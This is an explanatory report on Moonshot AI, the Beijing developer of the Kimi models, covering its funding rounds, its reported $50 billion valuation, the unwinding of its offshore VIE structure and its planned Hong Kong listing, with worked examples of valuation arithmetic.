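# Moonshot AI's $50 billion valuation and its plan to list in Hong Kong

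## Moonshot AI, its Kimi models and the terms used in a share listing

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi series of AI models. In early October 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot had closed its last private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming for an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. An IPO is the first sale of a company's shares to the public, which then trade on an exchange. In its version of the report, *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026), the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan wrote that Moonshot might raise up to $5 billion. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, cautioned that scrutiny by Chinese regulators could still change the timetable and the final valuation.

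### The company and its investors

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, former classmates at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Moonshot in March 2023. Yang, the chief executive, holds a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and had worked at Google and Meta. The company's Chinese name, which means "the dark side of the moon", comes from Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album. Moonshot had about 300 employees in 2026, few for a company valued at $50 billion.

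Moonshot's first product was the Kimi chatbot, released in October 2023. It drew attention in China because it could take in up to 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation. Early in 2025 another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, released its R1 model and took much of that attention away. Moonshot responded by cutting its spending on advertising and Android distribution, according to Song in *Moonshot AI raises $2 billion at valuation above $20 billion*. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, a model that anyone could download. K2.5 came out in January 2026, K2.6 in April and the much larger K3 in July.

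Moonshot earns money mainly by selling several subscription plans to chatbot users and charging businesses for access to the underlying models, as ChinaTechNews.com described in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Much of the business access runs through an API, an interface that lets customers' software call a model, and customers pay by use. Moonshot also offers Kimi Code, a programming tool, and Kimi Work, an agent for general office tasks.

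Moonshot's longest-standing large shareholders are Chinese technology groups and venture capital firms. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China). Three more investors joined in May 2026: Meituan, China's largest food delivery company; China Mobile, the state-backed telecoms operator; and CPE, a private equity firm formerly called CITIC Private Equity.

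### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, subject to its licence. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. Several outlets call the Kimi models "open source", a looser term. Moonshot mainly publishes the trained weights, which users can run and modify but which aren't enough to repeat the training.

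Moonshot may receive nothing when customers run Kimi on their own machines or rent it from a hosting firm, which is a drawback for a company about to sell shares. The American company Anysphere, for example, built the Composer 2 model in its coding tool Cursor on top of K2.5.

The size of the models and the terms of their licence limit the loss. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) reports that K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, divided among 384 smaller networks called experts. Even in a compact format that uses half a byte per parameter, the model fills about 500 gigabytes of memory, so most customers will find it easier to pay another company to run it. K3's licence requires a hosting firm that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to the model to reach a commercial agreement with Moonshot and share up to 30% of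 that revenue. China Money Network reported in September that Moonshot was discussing such revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### How a funding round produces a valuation

A private company's valuation comes from the price investors pay for a small part of it, because the company has no public share price.

Take an invented company with 8 million shares. An investor agrees that it is worth $80 million as it stands, which makes $10 a share, and pays $20 million for 2 million newly created shares. There are now 10 million shares at $10 each, so the company is worth $100 million on paper, and the investor owns 20% of it. The $80 million is the pre-money valuation: what the parties take the company to be worth before it receives the new money. The $100 million is the post-money valuation, which includes the new money. The arithmetic also runs backwards from the stake:

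- post-money valuation = money invested ÷ fraction of the company bought (20 ÷ 0.20 = 100)
- pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − money invested (100 − 20 = 80)

The $100 million valuation is based on a purchase of only $20 million, and nobody has shown that all 10 million shares would sell at $10 each. If a second investor later pays $2 million for new shares that make up 1% of the company, the post-money valuation doubles to $200 million.

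The same calculation can be made for one of Moonshot's own rounds. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* records an investment of approximately $0.8 billion for a stake of approximately 36%, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 billion. Press accounts of the round that Alibaba led in February 2024 give $2.5 billion post-money. The difference may only mean that Alibaba bought some of its shares at a lower price, since the report's figure covers the whole fiscal year.

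KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* gives two valuations for Moonshot's summer 2026 round, $31.5 billion pre-money and $35 billion post-money. Later articles have used either number without a label. Comparing one round's pre-money figure with another's post-money figure misstates the growth between them.

### Funding up to May 2026

Moonshot's first funding round raised $60 million and valued the company at $300 million. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) lists larger rounds in 2024 at valuations of $2.5 billion in February and $3 billion in December. Other accounts describe an August 2024 round that included Tencent and valued the company at $3.3 billion. It is unclear from the sources which account is right, but the difference is small compared with Moonshot's later valuations.

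Yang told staff in an internal letter of 31 December 2025 that Moonshot had raised $500 million in its Series C (by convention, the third main round of venture funding) and held more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash. He also wrote that he was in no hurry to list, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet LatePost put the valuation at $4.3 billion and IDG Capital's contribution at $150 million, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). Pandaily's *Kimi Raises $500M in Series C, Cash Reserves Exceed RMB 10 Billion* specifies that the valuation was post-money.

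From January, reports of Moonshot's valuation appeared almost monthly, usually while a funding round was still open. GMT Eight's *Alibaba-Backed Moonshot AI Sees Valuation Jump After Hong Kong IPO Boom* (2026) put it at about $4.8 billion on 21 January. CnTechPost published *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) four weeks later. In late March, China Daily (2026), citing Bloomberg, described talks at a valuation of about $18 billion.

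Many articles repeated the figures for May, but the figures probably come from a single source. Yicai Global (2026) attributed them to Huafeng Capital, and SiliconANGLE traced them to a social media post by an investment advisory firm involved in the deal, presumably Huafeng. A firm that worked on the deal is well placed to know its terms but also has some interest in making it look good. The Next Web noted that Moonshot had not formally confirmed the valuation. A month later, Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) still described the round as on the verge of closing.

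| Date of round or report | Money raised or sought | Valuation | Status at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion post-money | Closed | The Next Web |
| December 2024 | Not given | $3 billion | Closed | The Next Web |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion post-money | Closed | Pandaily |
| January 2026 | Not given | About $4.8 billion | Closing | GMT Eight |
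| February 2026 | Not given | Over $10 billion | Near completion | CnTechPost |
| March 2026 | Up to $1 billion | About $18 billion | In talks | China Daily |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | Over $20 billion post-money | Still open on 8 June | The Next Web; Bloomberg |

The rows for early 2026 may overlap, because a company can extend a round and raise its price as it does so. China Daily mentioned more than $700 million from a round "earlier this year", which could mean January or February. With the money raised in December and May, that makes about $3.2 billion, but The Next Web counted over $3.9 billion in the six months to May. Some of the March talks therefore probably led to a deal that is missing from the table. Song puts the total since 2023 at more than 37.6 billion yuan, roughly $5.5 billion.

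Nearly all of the rise in Moonshot's valuation came in 2026. Between February 2024 and December 2025 it rose about 70%, from $2.5 billion to $4.3 billion. It then more than quadrupled in just over four months. The Next Web linked the May valuation to Kimi's fast-growing revenue. GMT Eight linked it to the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax, two competing Chinese AI developers, which had soared after listing in Hong Kong in January. By late March each company was worth roughly $40 billion, and Moonshot was making use of investors' appetite for its listed peers, according to China Daily. If so, Moonshot's valuation is not independent evidence of what AI companies are worth, because the investors who set it were looking at the share prices of two others.

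### Measures of revenue

Investors often compare such companies by revenue, and for young companies the usual figure is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription and usage income scaled up to a year. If a company took in $500,000 from subscribers and API customers last month, its ARR is $6 million. That number is unaudited, and the company has not yet earned it. Actual revenue will be higher if sales keep growing and lower if customers leave. Usage income is less certain than subscription income because an API customer can switch to a cheaper model without waiting for a subscription to run out. Kimi's ARR passed $200 million in April 2026, or about $17 million a month.

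A revenue multiple is a valuation divided by either yearly revenue or ARR, and the two can give very different results. Suppose the invented company, worth $100 million, had only $2 million in sales over the past year because most of its customers arrived recently. Its multiple is 50 on the past year's revenue and about 17 on ARR. Both are correct, but a seller of shares will prefer to quote the lower one.

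### What changes when shares trade on an exchange

Once a company lists, its private valuation is replaced by its market capitalisation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If the invented company's 10 million shares trade at $12, its market capitalisation is $120 million, and if the price falls to $11 the next morning, it is $110 million. Like a private valuation, market capitalisation applies the price of a few shares to all of them, but the way that price is set differs in important ways.

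In a private funding round, the company chooses which investors to approach. One lead investor typically negotiates the price, and the others accept it. Investors who think the price is far too high stay out, so the valuation doesn't reflect their view. On an exchange, shareholders who doubt the price can sell, which pushes it down.

Private investors also often buy preferred stock, as Alibaba did in 2024. These shares usually carry extra rights, commonly including the right to be repaid first if the company is sold. Suppose the investor who put $20 million into the invented company has that right, and the company is later sold for $50 million. A 20% share of the proceeds would be $10 million, so the investor takes back the original $20 million instead. The remaining $30 million goes to the holders of the 8 million ordinary shares, who get $3.75 a share, less than half the $10 at which the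 round valued those shares. The headline valuation of $100 million was calculated as if every share had the investor's protection. It is hard to judge from outside how far this applies to Moonshot, since the precise terms of Meituan's investment, for instance, are not public.

A private valuation also stays the same until the next funding round, while a listed company's share price responds to news every trading day. Private valuations are still useful evidence, because the investors paid real money and may have seen accounts that the public has not. Market prices can be unreliable too in the months after an IPO, when a lock-up (a period in which existing or early investors may not sell their shares) can leave only a small part of the company available to trade. A few buyers can then move the price a long way.

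H-shares are shares of a company incorporated in mainland China that trade in Hong Kong, where international investors can buy them freely. They are priced in Hong Kong dollars, about 7.8 to the US dollar. Moonshot used to have an offshore parent but has been moving its legal home to the mainland, so it would list H-shares. DeepSeek has chosen the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies, which Fortune (2026) likened to the Nasdaq in New York. Shares there trade in yuan, mostly among mainland investors, so largely different groups of buyers will set the two companies' share prices.

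## The $50 billion funding round and the listing plan

Moonshot's plan to list took shape in the first half of 2026. Yang had told staff at the end of December that he was in no hurry, and China Daily reported in late March that deliberations might still not lead to an IPO. Moonshot declined to comment then and has mostly declined or not replied since, so nearly all the details of the plan come from unnamed people.

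### The summer round and the shareholder resolution

In early June, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot was in early talks to raise more than $1 billion, and perhaps $2 billion, at a valuation of $30 billion. The round would be the company's third in six months. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, before the round had closed, and news of a plan to list followed within days.

PEdaily, a Chinese outlet, reported on the possible timing on 18 July. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had sent its investors a shareholder resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing. Bloomberg's sources took this as a sign that an IPO could come within six months. Moonshot had been preparing to list before K3 came out, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, which carries Bloomberg's text. The model's success therefore didn't prompt the decision to sell shares, though it may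 have raised their price.

Although a resolution of this kind does not set a date or price, it is better evidence than the talk in March because Moonshot had to send its shareholders a written proposal, and any of them could have contradicted the story.

Reports from the second half of July give several valuations for the round then closing. Bloomberg first valued Moonshot at more than $30 billion, then at $31.5 billion on 21 July. Jiang (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, cited one person who put the valuation at $30 billion. By 29 July Bloomberg was reporting $35 billion. These figures all describe the same round, before or after its $3.5 billion of new money, and Jiang's source was probably rounding.

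Moonshot had set out to raise only $1 billion to $2 billion, according to the later Bloomberg story, carried by ChinaTechNews.com as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The $3.5 billion bought 10% of the company. At the same price per share, the original target would have bought 3% to 6%, so raising more left the existing owners with a smaller share of a company with more cash. KrASIA lists China's National AI Industry Investment Fund among the reported lead investors.

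### The last private round

Moonshot was preparing another round before the summer one had closed. On 21 July Bloomberg reported that talks would start in August at a valuation of up to $50 billion, and that this would be the last outside investment before the IPO. That week's many other articles about a $50 billion valuation relied on Bloomberg's report. Quartz (2026) and *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) both credited Bloomberg for the figure. Jiang also took it from Bloomberg, though Jiang's own source separately gave August as the starting date.

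In August, the Chinese outlet 21 Finance cited one person familiar with the deal, who said that the round had opened at a $50 billion valuation and that institutions were registering the sums they meant to invest, according to TechNode. IPO Zaozhidao, a Chinese outlet that covers listings, reported that Moonshot had told interested investors to expect a final closing on 27 August, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*. A round can have several closings, at which investors complete their purchases, and nobody can join after the final one.

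The round may not have closed in August as planned. DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026), a newsflash of 2 September, describes it as still under way, and Bloomberg did not report that it had closed until 6 October. DoNews labels these newsflashes as AI-generated, so they deserve less weight than a reporter's article. The round could also have closed on time and gone unreported for weeks.

It is unclear whether the $50 billion valuation includes the new money. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026), Bloomberg's late-July story and IPO Zaozhidao all described the $50 billion target as a pre-money valuation, which excludes new money. In October, Kitson gave "around $50 billion" and Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026) gave $50 billion, but neither called the figure pre-money. If $50 billion is now the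 post-money figure, Moonshot accepted a lower price than it had sought.

How fast the share price rose depends on whether $50 billion is the pre-money or post-money valuation. The best comparison is between one round's post-money valuation and the next round's pre-money valuation, because the company has the same number of shares at both points if it issues none in between. If $50 billion is pre-money, the share price rose 43% in about ten weeks, based on the summer round's post-money valuation of $35 billion. If it is post-money, and the latest round also raised $3.5 billion, the pre-money valuation was $46.5 billion and the rise was 33%. Kitson mentions the summer round's pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion alongside the new $50 billion. Comparing them gives a rise of 59%, but that counts the $3.5 billion that investors paid in July as growth.

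The investors in the last round and the amounts they paid are not public. In early August, the Financial Times reported that Moonshot was bringing in several important state-backed investors in the hope of winning regulators' approval for the listing. *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026), an article on DoNews, summarises the report. Some of the state-backed money may have come in through the last round, which was open at the time, but the description also fits the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which KrASIA links to the summer round.

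The valuation is harder to judge without the amount raised, because a small purchase is weaker evidence of what the whole company is worth. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, a $500 million investment buys about 1% of the company, while $5 billion buys about 9%.

### The confidential filing

At the start of August, IFR, a Reuters publication, reported that Moonshot could apply to the Hong Kong Stock Exchange that month and raise about $3 billion. A denial appeared on 3 August, though accounts differ on who made it. *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026), in the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報), attributes it to Moonshot, and KrASIA also reported that Moonshot called IFR's report inaccurate. TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) attributes the denial to a person familiar with the matter. The denial concerned only the timing, and IPO Zaozhidao reported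 that Moonshot intended to file by 30 September.

LatePost reported on Wednesday 2 September that Moonshot had filed confidentially, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Reuters also reported the filing that month. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) added that Moonshot had that week submitted an A1 application, the form a company uses to apply for a Hong Kong listing. The week began on 31 August, so IFR's timing was off by a few days at most.

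Moonshot said it had no comment on the filing and nothing to disclose for now, according to DoNews. The application is confidential, so outsiders can't yet check the company's accounts or see who owns it. A published prospectus should give many of the missing details about the last round, including who invested and at what price.

### The size of the offering

The reported size of the IPO went up in early September. Reports on 3 September put it near $3 billion, in line with IFR's figure a month earlier. The next day Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot was considering raising up to $5 billion. Constantin (2026) warned in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* that sources were still briefing journalists on the number and that nobody should treat it as settled. The two figures don't strictly conflict, since an offering of "up to"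 $5 billion could end up raising $3 billion. Companies usually fix the size only shortly before the sale.

The share of the company that new investors would get depends on how much Moonshot raises and what the $50 billion refers to. The calculation below assumes that Moonshot sells only new shares. Every row except the first also assumes that the IPO price equals the price in the last private round. The first row instead treats $50 billion as the company's value after the IPO money is included. The size of the private round is not public, so the last row uses the $3.5 billion from the summer round.

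| What the $50 billion measures | Stake sold for $3 billion | Stake sold for $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the IPO | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Value after the last private round, before the IPO | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Value before a last private round of $3.5 billion | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The uncertainty over the size of the IPO therefore matters far more than whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. In every case, Moonshot would sell a tenth of the company or less.

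Either sum would be large for a Chinese AI developer. In January MiniMax raised $619 million in its IPO and Zhipu $560 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so even $3 billion would be about two and a half times their combined total. But Moonshot raised $3.5 billion privately in July, so it doesn't need a stock exchange to raise $3 billion. A listing also lets earlier investors sell their shares, once any lock-up ends, and makes it easier for the company to sell more shares later.

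### The banks and the early-look meetings

Bloomberg had reported earlier in the year that Moonshot was talking to Goldman Sachs and China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a Chinese investment bank, about working on an offering. Constantin writes that by September the sponsors were CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, and that Moonshot had added Bank of America as overall coordinator. In Hong Kong, a sponsor investigates the company, helps prepare its application and answers to the exchange for the quality of that work. An overall coordinator manages the sale, including advising on the price and how to divide the shares among buyers. Moonshot has not announced any of these appointments.

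The October reports added that Moonshot might begin preliminary talks with investors that month to gauge their interest. Bankers often call these early-look meetings. Before the offering formally opens, the banks introduce the company's executives to a few large investors, such as pension funds and asset managers. The executives explain the business, and the investors say what they think of it and roughly what they would pay. Investors don't place orders at these meetings, and neither side is committed to going ahead.

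In these meetings, the company learns roughly how many shares it could sell and at what price, and which parts of its case investors doubt. Investors get time to study the business before the offering, when they may have only days to decide. In Hong Kong, the meetings can also help the banks find cornerstone investors, who agree before the offering opens to buy a fixed amount at the IPO price and typically to hold it for six months.

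Moonshot would use such meetings mainly to test whether investors accept the $50 billion valuation. If several large funds thought the company was worth $40 billion, Moonshot could lower the price, sell fewer shares or wait, and avoid the embarrassment of a failed public offering. The feedback is only a rough guide, however, because funds that hope to buy have a reason to name a low price, and praise in a meeting doesn't commit them to buying. The banks also have a reason to encourage the IPO, since they usually earn most of their fees only if it goes ahead. It is unclear whether the meetings took place in October as planned, or what investors said.

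### A possible second listing in Shanghai

On 10 September the South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot was also considering a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes this to the company's need for cash and a crowded queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, another of the site's machine-written newsflashes, adds a third reason, the weak performance of AI shares in Hong Kong. According to the same newsflash, Moonshot would list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and in Shanghai afterwards.

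If that order is right, a Shanghai listing would give Moonshot a second group of buyers but would not shorten its wait in the Hong Kong queue. Moonshot could then sell a smaller stake in Hong Kong, at a time when prices there may be poor, and raise the rest later. The Shanghai listing would also require a second set of approvals and further reduce existing shareholders' stakes.

Kitson, by contrast, describes the money that AI companies are raising through Hong Kong listings as unprecedented. Both descriptions can be true. When many companies sell shares at once, the total raised can reach a record while the prices of shares already trading fall, because investors have limited money for one industry. Selling up to $5 billion of new shares would be difficult in that market.

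The Shanghai idea seems to have gone no further. Kitson's October account mentions only Hong Kong.

### What Moonshot has confirmed, and the position in November

| Date in 2026 | What was new | Outlet | Unnamed people cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Shareholder resolution; IPO possible within six months | Bloomberg | More than one |
| 21 July | Last private round planned at up to $50 billion | Bloomberg | More than one |
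| 22 July | Summer round closing at $30 billion; next round from August | South China Morning Post | One |
| Early August | Last round open at $50 billion | 21 Finance | One |
| Early August | Listing may have to wait until 2027 | Financial Times | Three, who disagreed |
| 2 September | Confidential filing in Hong Kong | LatePost, then Reuters | Unclear |
| 4 September | IPO of up to $5 billion; Bank of America added | Bloomberg | More than one |
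| 10 September | Possible second listing in Shanghai | South China Morning Post | At least one |
| 6 October | Last round closed at about $50 billion; IPO aimed for first quarter of 2027 | Bloomberg | More than one |

Moonshot has not publicly confirmed any of these steps. Its only substantive statement was the denial of an August filing, if the company did issue that denial. Some of the steps are better supported than others. Several outlets citing their own sources reported the $50 billion target, and both LatePost and Reuters reported the filing. Bloomberg is the only source for the $5 billion figure and for the round closing at a $50 billion valuation. It has a good record on Moonshot. It reported the summer round in June, and that round closed in July at slightly above the price it had given. But Bloomberg's sources, like the advisory firm behind the May figures, may benefit from reports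 of a high valuation.

The reported listing date has moved slightly later. In late July Bloomberg's sources thought an IPO was possible "as soon as 2026", and they still did on 4 September. Two of the Financial Times's sources had thought the listing might have to wait until 2027, while a third thought it could come earlier if Moonshot settled its regulatory problems. IPO Zaozhidao gave a range from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. By October the reported target was the first quarter of 2027, which, like most of the earlier dates, is the soonest the listing could happen.

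In what appears to be the most recent news of the plan, the Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Moonshot was still completing the corporate restructuring it needs for a "potential" Hong Kong IPO, according to Sacra, a firm that publishes research on private companies. In July, Bloomberg's sources had expected Moonshot to finish dismantling its offshore structure before August, so this work was running more than three months late. Kitson mentions reported data security investigations by Chinese government agencies, involving both Moonshot and DeepSeek, as another possible cause of delay. No change to the price, the size of the offering or the choice of Hong Kong seems to have been reported since October, and the latest reported target is still the first quarter of 2027.

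## How Moonshot became eligible for a Hong Kong listing

Until 2026, Moonshot's foreign investors held shares in an offshore parent rather than in the Beijing company that develops Kimi. Chinese regulators have become reluctant to let companies with that structure list in Hong Kong, so Moonshot has had to bring its ownership onshore, a restructuring it was still completing in November.

### The offshore holding structure

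An offshore holding structure, or red-chip structure, places a foreign company, often in the Cayman Islands, above a Chinese business. It gave start-ups a way around China's legal limits on foreign ownership in some industries, including internet and telecoms services. It also suited venture funds that invest in dollars, because Cayman law readily allows the preferred shares they usually ask for and a Cayman company can list in New York or Hong Kong.

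Where foreigners may not own the business, the foreign parent controls it through contracts instead of shares. The business is then called a variable interest entity (VIE). Chinese technology companies have raised money this way for more than two decades, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). A typical structure has four levels:

- Founders and investors own the Cayman company.
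- The Cayman company owns a company in Hong Kong.
- The Hong Kong company owns a subsidiary in mainland China.
- The subsidiary has contracts with the operating company, which holds the licences and belongs on paper to the founders or other Chinese citizens.

Investors buy new shares in the Cayman company with dollars, which pass down to the mainland subsidiary. The subsidiary converts them into yuan and lends the money to the operating company. The operating company pays its profits to the subsidiary as service fees, and the subsidiary sends them back up to the Cayman company as dividends. The founders give the subsidiary control of the operating company by signing over their votes, granting it an option to buy their shares and pledging those shares as security.

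Yang owned 78.968% of Moonshot's onshore company, while investors including Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan had put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side. Both figures come from the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026). Yang's 79% was a holding on paper and is weak evidence of how much of Moonshot's value belongs to him. Alibaba alone had acquired about 36% of the company by March 2024.

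Investors in a VIE depend on contracts whose legal standing is unsettled. China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, doesn't make clear whether a business that foreigners control by contract counts as foreign-invested, according to another company's draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the exchange's publication site. A later law could classify such businesses as foreign-invested, and the limits on foreign ownership would then apply to them.

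### What Chinese regulators changed in 2026

Since March 2023, Chinese companies have had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) before listing abroad or in Hong Kong. Caixin counted 470 filings up to 17 April 2026, of which only 28 (6%) came from companies with a VIE. The law firm Han Kun (2026) found a similar share for 2025, when seven of the 131 companies that the CSRC cleared for Hong Kong had a VIE. But a company with a VIE could still list at the start of 2026. MiniMax, which also had a Cayman parent, did so in January.

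The regulators then became stricter about VIEs without formally banning them. The CSRC often asked companies to show why they needed one. After clearing Manycore Tech, a Hangzhou start-up, on 12 February, it approved no other company with a VIE in the next two months. The Standard's *Moonshot AI plans to restructure corporate framework for HK IPO* mentions a wish to prevent capital outflows as a motive, while Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) describes an effort to strengthen oversight and simplify compliance.

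Moonshot first sought an exemption. In the week of 19 May, it emailed shareholders that it would dismantle the structure instead, which suggested that an exemption had become unlikely, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, King & Wood Mallesons, a large Chinese law firm, had advised AI companies not to rush into such changes. But without an exemption, Moonshot's only alternative was to delay the listing.

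State-backed investors make an offshore parent harder to justify. Caixin gives the example of StepFun, a Shanghai AI developer that also plans to list. StepFun's state shareholders need approval for outbound investment before they can hold shares in a foreign parent, and regulators ask why a company with so much domestic money needs one. Moonshot probably faced the same problems, since it took money from China Mobile in May and reportedly from the National AI Industry Investment Fund in July.

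### Unwinding the structure

Only a joint-stock company incorporated in mainland China can issue H-shares. Moonshot therefore had to turn its Beijing company into one and move its investors there. It has disclosed almost nothing about how it is doing so, but such reorganisations usually follow the same pattern.

The company first needs its investors' consent, because preferred shares often carry veto rights. Moonshot began seeking it with an email in May. According to Caixin, the negotiations would have to cover investors' exits, employees' options and redemption rights, which let investors make the company buy back their shares.

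Investors then exchange their offshore shares for shares in the onshore company. Usually the onshore company issues new shares to them, and the Cayman company buys back and cancels the old ones. Yang's 79% stake in the Beijing company would have to fall sharply for the other shareholders to receive their stakes.

Foreign funds can either sell their shares or become direct shareholders of the onshore company. Moonshot planned a joint venture that would let dollar funds such as 5Y, IDG and HSG remain invested, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CnTechPost. How much they may own depends on China's negative list, which names the industries that are closed to foreign investors or open only on conditions. Caixin describes language models as a grey area because rules on data security, privacy and algorithms also apply to them.

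The exchange of shares can create a tax bill. For example, if a foreign fund paid $10 million for offshore shares that are now worth $60 million, the Chinese tax authorities may treat the exchange as a sale and charge 10% of the $50 million gain. The fund would then owe $5 million without having received any cash. Some reorganisations qualify for relief, but it is unclear whether Moonshot's investors do. Their gains are large because Moonshot began the process after its valuation rose steeply in early 2026.

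The yuan isn't freely convertible, so foreign investors' new holdings also need registration under China's currency rules, usually through a bank. Dollars still in the Cayman company must enter China as registered capital or go back to investors. This work seems to have been unfinished in August, when the Financial Times reported, according to 杨's summary, that Moonshot might still have to deal with the offshore entity that had raised its dollars.

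Finally, the parties cancel the VIE contracts and the onshore company becomes a joint-stock company. Moonshot registered that conversion on 29 July, according to TMTPost's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记，市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司*. It also registered Zhang Yutong as a director and Song Sijia as head of finance.

The conversion gave Moonshot a company that could apply for H-shares, but it came only ten weeks after the email to shareholders and did not complete the unwinding. The Information wrote of the overhaul in the past tense in early September, but the Wall Street Journal still described it as incomplete in mid-November. The Journal is probably right, because a full unwinding takes six to 12 months, plus regulatory reviews, according to Caixin. Counting from mid-May, it would finish between mid-November 2026 and mid-May 2027. On that timeline, the August target mentioned by Bloomberg's sources was optimistic from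 the start. If the unwinding took the full 12 months, Moonshot would also miss a first-quarter listing.

### From the application to the first trading day

An A1 application includes a nearly complete draft of the company's prospectus. On 24 July 2026 the exchange gave every new applicant the option of keeping that draft unpublished. The exchange's owner, Hong Kong Exchanges and Clearing (HKEX), announced the change in *Exchange Publishes Consultation Conclusions on Proposals to Enhance Listing Competitiveness* (2026). Specialist technology companies had already had this option since May 2025, so Moonshot could probably have filed confidentially without the change.

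Another change in July made more difference to Moonshot. The exchange gave up its express power to make a company publish its draft application if news of a confidential filing leaked, according to HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026). LatePost's report of the filing in September therefore did not force Moonshot to publish its accounts. Applicants must still have the exchange review any publicity about the share sale before they release it in Hong Kong, and the exchange can suspend its review of an application if they don't. Moonshot has refused to comment since September, as one would expect of any applicant.

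The company must also file with the CSRC within three working days of applying in Hong Kong. The CSRC officially takes 20 working days once it has all the documents, but its questions and consultations with other ministries often extend this to several months. The reported data security investigations could affect the review, because the CSRC can ask other agencies for their opinion before it clears a company.

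Meanwhile, the exchange and Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) send the company questions about its draft. In 2024 they said they would each take no more than 40 business days for up to two rounds of comments on a sound application, and they allowed about 60 more for the company's answers. The application then goes to a hearing before the exchange's Listing Committee. A mainland company normally needs the CSRC's clearance before that hearing.

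After the hearing, the company publishes a near-final prospectus, known as a post-hearing information pack. It must do this before the banks start bookbuilding, when they collect investors' orders at different prices. The public offer opens with the final prospectus and lasts at least three business days. The company and its banks then set the price, and trading usually begins two business days later.

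| Step | Usual duration | Approximate timing after a filing on 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the exchange and the SFC, and answers | Up to 100 business days | Until late January 2027 |
| CSRC filing, at the same time | 20 working days officially; often several months | October 2026 to early 2027 |
| Hearing and near-final prospectus | One to two weeks | Early February |
| Bookbuilding, public offer and price-setting | Two to three weeks | Late February or early March |
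| First trading day | Two business days after pricing | First half of March |

A filing in early September therefore fits a listing in the first quarter of 2027, with a few weeks to spare. The table allows for the Lunar New Year holiday, which begins on 6 February. A quick round of questions and answers could allow a January listing, but the CSRC or the unfinished restructuring could just as easily delay it. The crowded queue that Ruberry described in September makes an early date less likely.

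A short delay could turn into a longer one. Moonshot's application will lapse after six months, in early March, although the company can renew it with updated documents. The audited accounts in a Hong Kong prospectus must also be no more than six months old, so Moonshot could use accounts to 30 September only if it published the prospectus by 31 March. After that it would need newer figures, probably for the whole of 2026, and auditing those could take until well into the spring.

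### The rules for specialist technology companies

Moonshot will probably list under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which has offered technology companies a separate route to listing since March 2023. The chapter covers five industries, according to HKEX's *Listing of Specialist Technology Companies*, and AI falls under next-generation information technology.

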